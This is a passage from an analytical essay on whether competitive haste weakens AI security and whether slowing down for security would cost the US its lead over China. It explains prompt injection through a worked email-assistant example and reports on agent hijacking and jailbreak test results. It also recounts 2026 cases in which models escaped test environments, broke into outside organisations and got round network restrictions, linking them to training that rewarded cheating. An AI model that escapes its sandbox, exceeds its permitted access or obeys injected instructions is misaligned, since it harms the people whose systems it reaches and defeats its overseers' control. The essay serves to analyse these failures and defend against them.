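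The assumption that two months of work would cut the chance of theft to 10% is also optimistic. That might be possible against criminals, but it would be surprising against a major power, given how long RAND expects the highest level of security to take. But the pause needs to cut the chance only to about 39% to break even. Much security work can also be done alongside development, where it costs money but causes little or no delay.

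In *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Jordan doubts that better security is good, and imagines a world where anyone can steal any model. Being first would be worth very little there, so developers would have less reason to race. By the same logic, good security makes winning more valuable and could speed up the race. That is a fair point about incentives, but in the world Jordan imagines, any thief could also get any dangerous model.

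Even when the calculation clearly favours security, a company may decide against it. The 12-month lead is over a foreign rival, and much of the benefit of keeping it goes to the country. The company's most pressing competitors are probably at home, and its lead over them is much smaller. If it is one month ahead of the next American developer, a two-month pause to improve security would put it a month behind, even if no one ever tried to steal its model.

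One company's sacrifice might also achieve little. Suppose three American companies have equally good models, and each has an independent 50% chance of losing its model to the same foreign government. The chance that the government gets at least one model is 87.5%. If one company cuts its own chance to 10%, the overall chance falls only to 77.5%, because the government can still steal from the other two. If all three cut their chances to 10%, the overall chance falls to about 27%.

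## Which AI security failures can be traced to haste?

To blame haste for a failure, we need evidence that someone skipped a known precaution because of time pressure or a rival. The amount of such evidence varies a lot among the AI security failures made public since 2025. In the best-documented case, a company's own models broke out of a test.

### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*, the model's rapid adoption led Wiz, a cloud security company, to check DeepSeek's security. Within minutes Wiz found a database that anyone on the internet could open, and take full control of, without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations with the chatbot and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database promptly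 after Wiz reported it. Communications of the ACM dates Wiz's announcement to 29 January, nine days after R1's release.

DeepSeek certainly skipped one of the best-known security precautions, putting a password on a database, but the reason is less clear. Wiz concluded that the "rapid pace of adoption often leads to overlooking security", but it had examined DeepSeek only from outside and knew nothing of its deadlines. Wiz also sells products that find this kind of mistake.

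Two details count against haste as the cause. Setting a password takes minutes, so skipping this step would have saved almost no time. The log entries also went back to 6 January, two weeks before R1's release, so the database was probably in use before the rush of new customers. It isn't clear from the logs when the database became reachable from outside. Staff may still have been hurrying to get R1 ready, but companies also leave data unprotected when they aren't rushed, and ordinary error seems more likely.

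### The American tests of DeepSeek's models

Eight months later the US government published a much broader assessment, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), some of them public and others that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

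Two of the results concern security:

- **Hijacking.** CAISI gave the models tasks to carry out as agents, meaning AI systems that take actions and don't just answer questions, and exposed them to malicious instructions designed to divert them. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.
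- **Jailbreaking.** When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.

The hijacking result matters more to DeepSeek's customers than the jailbreak result, because a hijacked agent harms the honest person using it. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a criminal can remove a model's safeguards without a jailbreak.

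An obvious objection is that the evaluator belongs to a rival state. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events, which is a fair question, though a neutral tester might not have put it beside security. It also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance, but this doesn't mean that American models were generally cheaper.

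This is a good reason to distrust the framing, but a weaker reason to distrust the numbers. Anyone can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the public tests, and it would be hard to produce a gap between 94% and 8% by choosing unfavorable questions. CAISI has also published results favorable to DeepSeek. NIST reported that in CAISI's tests the later V4 Pro model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 74% to 72% on a set of science problems and by 97% to 92% on a mathematics contest.

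Even if all its figures are correct, the evaluation measures how easily DeepSeek's models fail, not why. Training a model to resist manipulation takes time, money and expertise, and DeepSeek may have lacked any of these. V3.1, its best-performing model, was not its most secure, which weakly suggests that the company cares more about performance than security. But it could have the same priorities even without competitors.

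### Instructions hidden in data

What CAISI calls hijacking is the result of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read. A language model receives its user's request, and everything it reads while carrying out that request, as one stream of text. It has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are orders and which are only information. An attack on an email assistant could go like this:

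1. A user asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages.
2. One message comes from a stranger and contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address.
3. The model mistakes the sentence for part of its task.
4. If the assistant has permission to send email, it forwards the invoices, and the user may see nothing but an ordinary summary.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website's form runs as a command in its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Nobody has an equally dependable method for language models, although the American models' scores in CAISI's test suggest that training helps a good deal.

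Companies that sold agents after 2022 therefore knew about the danger and had only partial remedies for it. A company can make an agent ask for approval before it does anything important. It can also avoid giving any one agent all three things an attacker generally needs to steal data: access to private data, exposure to strangers' text, and a way to send information out. Both precautions make the agent less useful. For example, an email assistant that can't read strangers' messages can't do much of its job.

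In June 2025, the research group Aim Labs disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers. Competition may have hurried the product to market, but the leak also depended on Copilot's broad access to mail and files, which was the main reason to buy it. Microsoft had similarly switched on Windows features by default in the 1990s to appeal to buyers.

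### The Model Context Protocol

Hidden instructions do little harm when a chatbot can only produce text. They became more dangerous as companies connected agents to email, files and code, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Before MCP, developers usually had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each outside service, so ten applications and 100 services could need 1,000 connections. With MCP, each application and each service needs to support the protocol only once, which reduces the total to 110 implementations.

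MCP has a strong network effect, since each new service makes it more useful to applications and each new application makes it more useful to services. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft announced support for it within about six months.

The first version of the protocol had no standard way for a service to check who was connecting (authentication) or what they were allowed to do (authorisation). Its designers knew this, and wrote in the specification that they were considering how to add both and that developers could make their own arrangements in the meantime. Vint Cerf had taken much the same view of encryption on the early internet.

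There was also a decent technical excuse. Early MCP connections mostly ran between two programs on the same person's computer, where the operating system already controlled access. The gap mattered more once people put MCP services on the open internet. The designers then filled it in stages:

- **March 2025.** A revision added rules for authorisation based on OAuth, the standard behind the buttons that let one app use your account with another.
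- **June 2025.** Applications had to state which service a token was for, so that a malicious service couldn't collect a token and use it somewhere else.
- **November 2025.** Another revision changed how applications identify themselves and let them ask for further permissions only when they need them.

MCP's first authorisation rules came four months after its release. That was very quick by the standards of the internet, where the main repair for the routing protocol took 23 years. But revising the specification did not change the services people had already built, and authorisation remained optional. In July 2025 Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 MCP services exposed on the internet. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring credentials.

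Authorisation also does not stop prompt injection. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could get an agent to copy information out of its owner's private projects by posting a message on a public software project. The agent had the owner's permission to access those projects through MCP, and every credential was genuine. Peter Denning's caller ID would have failed against the Morris worm for a similar reason.

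MCP only partly meets the test for haste. Anthropic knowingly postponed a precaution, but it did not give a deadline or a competitor as its reason. Wanting wide adoption would have been reason enough to keep the first version simple. MCP is also an odd example of racing, because Anthropic gave it away and its main competitors adopted it.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

In July 2026, several OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the chronology. Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds details from OpenAI's technical report.

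| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a model getting round its restrictions | Did not make the significance clear to those who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff investigated and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage | Made repairs and restarted the tests |
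| 11 July | The models broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Another alert | Began stopping tests and investigating more widely |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

OpenAI took nine days to understand that its models had carried out the intrusion. By then, about eight weeks had passed since the first warning. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, so its account was public for the last four of those nine days. Sabin quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

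These dates alone do not prove haste. On-call staff who let a test continue may be trying to keep to a schedule, or may have misjudged an alert. OpenAI's explanation for 5 July is that the people in charge of the response did not know what the other team had seen in May. That sounds like poor communication in a large organisation, which can happen without a deadline.

The better evidence comes from before the incident. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

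This case meets the test almost perfectly, because the employees named a precaution and the executives declined it, citing time. OpenAI was already using the precaution elsewhere. An OpenAI employee told Booth (2026) for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company carefully monitored what agents did on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. The same employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

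There are some reasons for caution. The Times had seen the messages, but the claim that nothing changed comes from anonymous staff. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, includes OpenAI's reply that it takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. OpenAI also conceded that it needed to improve faster.

It is harder to say whether better monitoring would have prevented the intrusion. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks beforehand, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Closer monitoring would have given them more information and perhaps a clearer idea of what was happening, but someone would still have had to stop the test. At most, I expect the emails to show that haste removed one good chance to catch the problem, and OpenAI missed at least three others for reasons that remain unclear.

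Other causes had nothing to do with monitoring. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the models' alignment had failed as much as its own security. Sabin reports that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting past obstacles in ways their developers did not intend. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI contractor who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI's test environment was separated only by software and still had a connection to an internal service. Physical separation is a well-known precaution, but it is inconvenient, so a company might skip it even when it is not in a hurry.

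An outside investigation did not settle the matter. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, to study the incident. They had six days to get through more than a million messages, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). OpenAI limited them to the period between 26 June and 13 July, which leaves out both the warning in May and the eventual discovery. They were also studying the models' behaviour rather than the executives' decisions. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, so documents may still emerge.

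OpenAI did not have to tell the public anything. As Booth explains, California and New York require large developers to disclose only safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most known incidents are therefore ones that companies chose to reveal or that victims noticed.

### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents. The earliest was in April. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

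The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, the company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic lists several known precautions that could have helped, such as checking every connection before a test, watching the logs as it ran, and reading more of the transcripts afterwards. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and does not mention a deadline, so by its account the cause was ordinary error rather than haste.

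The failures were rare, which helps to explain why nobody noticed them. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 47% chance. Sampling saves money and effort, so a company with no rivals might also do it.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described something closer to haste. Models learn partly by practising in training environments, simulated tasks that reward success. The report says that by spring 2026 the company was producing these environments "faster than our systems could vet them", and that some of them rewarded cheating. In April Anthropic stopped changing its main models' environments for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10% of these environments. It suspects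 that flaws it missed may have contributed to the three incidents.

To test the general idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model would break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly in the same simulations. So flawed training can produce this behaviour, but the experiment is only weak evidence that it did so in April, because the models involved then had gone through Anthropic's normal training.

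The training environments are therefore partly a case of haste. Anthropic produced them faster than it applied a known precaution, but it does not blame a competitor, and it eventually stopped to catch up. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, much as Microsoft had in 2002. That work did not cover the tests that outside companies ran. As at Microsoft, the part of the company that had not yet had its own crisis was the last to improve.

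Anthropic's account could easily lead readers to underestimate the role of haste. The company says it follows a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers look for faulty procedures instead of culprits. This encourages people to be honest about mistakes, but it is a poor way to find out whether a manager was in a hurry.

杨 reports that Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents, so one company's bad management can't be the whole explanation. The commercial race between all four companies may be to blame, but so may the new kind of test they were all running on models that had suddenly become good at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute, which has no products to sell, offers a rough comparison. According to Anthropic, the institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The case differs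 because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and developers' release dates may put the institute under time pressure too. Still, it suggests that a tester can lose control of a model even without commercial rivals.

### Release dates, rivals and foreign states

Commentators have claimed more than the documents show. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, summed up the Times report as "They raced ahead, anyway" and blamed greed. Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security company, said that OpenAI's defences were what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and was keener to beat its competitors than to protect its own systems, according to 杨. Both may be right, but in the Times's account of their reply, the executives referred to releasing models on time and did not name a competitor. A company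 can also set a release date to please investors or to keep a promise to customers.

Other employees made the link to competitors. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. Staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and some left meetings with OpenAI's leaders believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. These people were much closer to events than Marcus or Saxe, but they were still interpreting what managers wanted. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. In August it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

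Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the broadest claim when he wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. If he is right, the companies' race with one another is weakening their defences against foreign states, whereas the usual complaint is that fear of China makes developers careless.

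Rivalry between states appears in these cases mostly as a threat or as background. The employees in the Reuters report worried that foreign governments could get OpenAI's secrets fairly easily, partly because anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects. In October 2026 federal agents charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that he had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet decided whether he did it, and Saudi Arabia is not the rival that American politicians usually have in mind.

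China's part in the Hugging Face incident was, if anything, helpful. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese open model helped with the defence. Lutnick's remarks about "adversary AI" are the clearest expression of national rivalry in these cases, and he made them about tests that exposed security flaws. No one who skipped a precaution is on record as citing competition with China as the reason.

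## Would slowing down for security hand the lead to a rival?

People who oppose slowing AI development usually give China as the reason. If a delay would let a hostile government get the most powerful AI first, even a sensible precaution might do more harm than good.

### The case for speed

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the year 2028. In the better one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and made it hard for Chinese companies to distill American models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the worse one, the United States has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of AI than the United States does because it adopts it faster in its factories and armed forces.

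The paper argues that a government can put a model's new abilities to military use within weeks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, could find software flaws and combine them into an attack on its own. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure. Instead, defenders got it early, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

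A rival may also be less careful. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. That evidence is now dated, because several Chinese companies took new precautions in the autumn of 2026. And the most serious known escape of a model happened at an American company, OpenAI.

The argument most relevant to security is that a lead makes it easier to be cautious later. With a rival close behind, companies feel pressure to release models early, and governments hesitate to regulate. A developer that is a year ahead can wait and test. The simple race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the same result, so someone who cares a great deal about security could reasonably want a big lead before slowing down.

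Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that precautions can keep up. But in a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because a China that got ahead could "militarily dominate democracies". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

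Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the American lead at seven to nine months, so the United States could use up its whole lead and still not gain a year. To get the rest, it would need China's agreement or the larger lead that Anthropic hoped for in May. This helps explain why Anthropic wants both a slowdown and tighter export controls, though the controls would also hurt its Chinese competitors.

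Some critics think even a limited slowdown goes too far. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded one of them, Qwen, three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that Amodei's plan would keep American companies out of that contest, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is public. This is a good objection to some rules but not to every delay, since a company that pauses to protect the weights of a closed model loses nothing in the open-weight contest.

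In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) distrusts the proposal for a different reason. When Amodei made it, Anthropic was beating OpenAI and preparing to go public, and a general slowdown tends to suit whoever is ahead. That is a reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but it leaves open what the pace should be.

### The gap in computing power

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the race with China seriously, thinks precautions cost too little to affect it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. The safety laws under discussion when he wrote would have required large developers to publish their safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they found. He estimates that these laws would add about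 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. With both in force, an American model that could have been ten times as big as China's best would be 9.8 times as big.

If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, and each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, losing 2% of computing power to security would shorten the lead by three to six days.

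Other estimates of the gap are similar. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That figure compares only two sites. For the countries as a whole, Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack expects the American developer to work about 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese developer's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

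Parrack also considers how much computing power each country would have left, after research, for putting AI to work. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and the United States has nine, and each spends half a unit on research. China then has half a unit left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

This reply has three problems. First, Alexander's 1–2% covers only fairly light rules. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. If everything American developers do required a similar increase, a tenfold advantage would shrink to 8.3, a loss of one to two months on the same conversion. The highest level of protection for weights would be far more burdensome.

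The more serious problem is that a tenfold advantage hasn't produced a lead of one to two years. Anthropic blames distillation and evasion of the export controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. This is possible because American law covers the sale of chips but not their use from abroad.

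The gap in computing power also depends on policy. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled, 10 times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much if it allowed sales of advanced chips to China. The Trump administration has since reopened some sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, forecasts a policy somewhere between strictly enforcing export controls and trading them away in deals with China.

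Even so, I think Alexander is mostly right about the light rules he had in mind. His comparison also helps test whether people who oppose precautions because of China are mainly concerned with the race. Selling China advanced chips would reduce the United States' advantage far more than those rules would, so someone who objects to the rules but not to the sales probably has other concerns in mind.

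### More than one race

Brookings describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes" because of both constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a strategy some observers call "fast follow". In this strategy, China accepts that its models will be a year or two behind while it spends about ten years catching up on chips. Meanwhile, it tries to get ahead by building AI into robots, factories and weapons.

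If that is right, a pause in training the next model would do little to set the United States back in the contest China cares about most, because businesses can keep using the existing models. Rules that slow adoption would matter more. Alexander's example is a 2024 Colorado law that requires institutions using AI for decisions, such as schools and hospitals, to assess its effects every year.

Bauschard adds that "leading in AI" means little until someone says what the leader can do to the other side. A higher benchmark score doesn't give a country minerals or drones, but the ability to carry out an attack that the other side can't detect or recover from would be a real advantage.

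Anthropic accepts much of this. In its paper, it lists four fronts of competition, including adoption at home and sales abroad, and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But it considers model intelligence the most important front because it drives the others. Hacking supports this view, since an attacker benefits from the best model whether or not the country's hospitals use AI. Chinese developers may also be competing on other fronts because they lack the chips to lead on model intelligence. If so, their priorities could change as soon as they had more chips.

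### Danger to the winner

In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence would make the United States less safe even if it won. They reason that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. The Americans would also have to learn quickly how to control something more powerful than any army. If they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could ignore Congress and the courts.

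Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each would prefer that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Some invented numbers show how much trust this takes. Say a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If the chance that its rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 1 + 2p, so holding back is the better choice if p is above 50%. If being left behind is much worse and scores −4, holding back is worth 8p − 4, and p has to be above 83%.

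Much of the disagreement between Amodei and his opponents is about that last score. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a disaster needs to be nearly certain that China is holding back before agreeing to slow down. Katzke and Futerman expect that intelligence agencies can provide enough assurance, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres unlike those for ordinary AI. That was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. Commercial developers already have data centres on that scale and use their current models to help build new ones, so it would be hard to tell from outside where ordinary development ends and a superintelligence project begins.

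Any agreement would also have to be acceptable to China. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The large, lasting lead that Anthropic wants as a basis for negotiation could therefore make a deal harder to reach. Such a lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

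### Talking a race into existence

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of the race itself. Such talk can make other countries feel threatened and discourage them from cooperating, even if nobody was already racing. They may then speed up, which makes the claim true. The missile race of the 1950s began in much this way, when the United States hurried to close a gap that didn't exist.

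Governments respond to what their rivals do as well as to what they say. China published its plan for AI leadership in 2017, and the United States restricted chip sales to China in 2022. Less hostile speeches would not have led either country to ignore the other's actions. A government that played down a real rival could also be slow to protect its companies from that rival's spies.

There isn't much evidence that talk of a race affects security in particular. A conference participant's complaint in Shanghai about the Action Plan suggests that it does, but several Chinese companies added precautions anyway. The rhetoric may hurt the chances of an agreement between governments more than it hurts the precautions companies take on their own.

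### When rivalry improves security

Rivalry can also make companies and states more careful, because they guard what they think their rivals want. Biden's reporting rule is one example, since many of his advisers believed strongly in a race with China. Distillation has even given competitors a reason to help one another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all condemned it, and Anthropic wants the government to make it easier for American developers to share information about such attacks.

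Worries about AI safety can also lead to better security. California's SB 53, a law that Astral Codex Ten attributes to the AI safety movement, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased model weights. Measures that stop a hostile AI from escaping a data centre also help keep out spies.

But fear of a rival improves only some kinds of security. It gives a company a reason to protect its weights and training methods, but much less reason to fix an AI office assistant that strangers can hijack. It can also encourage secrecy that makes AI systems harder to contain. Katzke and Futerman warn that a secret military project would lose the open research it needs to control its own systems. They also point out that secrecy doesn't reliably keep spies out, since critical information leaked from the Manhattan Project to foreign powers.

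### What happened when companies slowed down

Three recent delays give some idea of what slowing down costs.

OpenAI announced the first on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It also put its largest planned run on hold.

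*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new monitoring, which checks everything the most capable models write during this training and is supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses the extra 20% of computing power.

OpenAI was behind Anthropic in revenue when it slowed down. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would delay later ones. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is really for safety, and Yicai mentions a suspicion among online commentators that companies could use safety to excuse a training run that was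 going badly.

OpenAI didn't obviously lose customers because of the pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that GPT-6 Astra was out by 11 September, and that its users needed so much computing power that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. We don't know whether the model would have come out sooner without the pause.

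The second pause began on 20 September, after another escape. According to Qianlong, a Beijing news site, an AI agent working on a search task exploited weak filtering of DNS, the internet's directory service, to get round its network restrictions and reach a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI's improvements after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

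The monitoring, however, seems to have worked. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later, whereas in July OpenAI had needed nine days to understand what its models had done. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models until 1 October, according to its later report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, but ChatGPT kept running. The company abandoned that training run, so it lost more than 11 days of work, but it hasn't said how much more.

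Anthropic's delay is closer to what advocates of security have in mind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei, the company's CEO, said the delay was mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

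| | Length | Known cost | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | About two weeks, longer for the largest run | Later releases delayed | New model out by 11 September, with more demand than OpenAI could serve |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | One training run abandoned | No clear effect on customers |
| Anthropic, autumn | At least six weeks | Not published | Too early to tell |

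These cases show little more than that a company in a close race can slow down without collapsing. OpenAI acted only after its models had escaped, much as Microsoft acted after the worms. Anthropic acted without such a crisis, but it was the leader. It also had good reason to want to look responsible, since it revealed the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, in an essay that asked for new laws. None of the three delays shows how a company would behave if it were likely to lose the lead by pausing.

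### The facts in dispute

How long the United States can delay without losing its lead depends first on the size of that lead. A lead of months, as some estimates put it, would allow a few short pauses. Parrack thinks the American advantage in computing power is worth several years, which would allow much more delay.

A delay may also shorten the lead by less than the length of the delay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that slowing American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less to steal. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying, but if it were half, a two-month American delay would shorten the lead by only one month.

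Precautions vary even more in how much delay they cause. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. At the high end, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making their models more capable. It estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

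| Precaution | Delay | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Light safety laws, at 1–2% of training costs | Two to six days | 1–3% |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 5% |
| Anthropic's wait before using a new model in research | 14 days | 6% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | At least 17% |
| A 15% cap on research computing | About a year | 150% |

The shares are rough. A company can do other work during a pause, so it may lose less time than the table suggests. But delays can also add up, and a company that trained four frontier models a year would spend eight weeks of the year waiting. Skipping a precaution can also cause delays. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

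The case for a delay also depends on how much a rival would gain by theft. With the invented figures used earlier and an eight-month lead, Anthropic's six-week delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft from 50% to about 38%. The delay is harder to justify if a thief would gain little, because free models are nearly as good or because it lacks the chips to run what it steals. If a stolen model could help a rival build the next one, the United States would lose more of its lead than the months it lost at first.

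The purpose of a delay matters as much as its length. Six weeks spent protecting model weights from theft may preserve more of the lead than it uses up. Spending the same time making an AI assistant harder to hijack may be just as worthwhile, but it benefits the assistant's users and shortens the lead by the full six weeks.

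## What could make security keep pace with AI development?

Companies pay for security themselves, while much of the benefit goes to their customers or their country. Governments can change these incentives by making careless companies pay, making neglect public, setting rules that bind all competitors at once, or sharing the cost. Rival states can also agree on some precautions. By December 2026, people had tried or proposed all of these remedies, but few had the force of law.

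### Making the careless pay

The European Union has gone furthest in making careless companies pay, with its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. The Act covers nearly all hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. (Cars, medical devices and a few other products have their own rules.) It turns secure by design into a legal duty. A manufacturer must:

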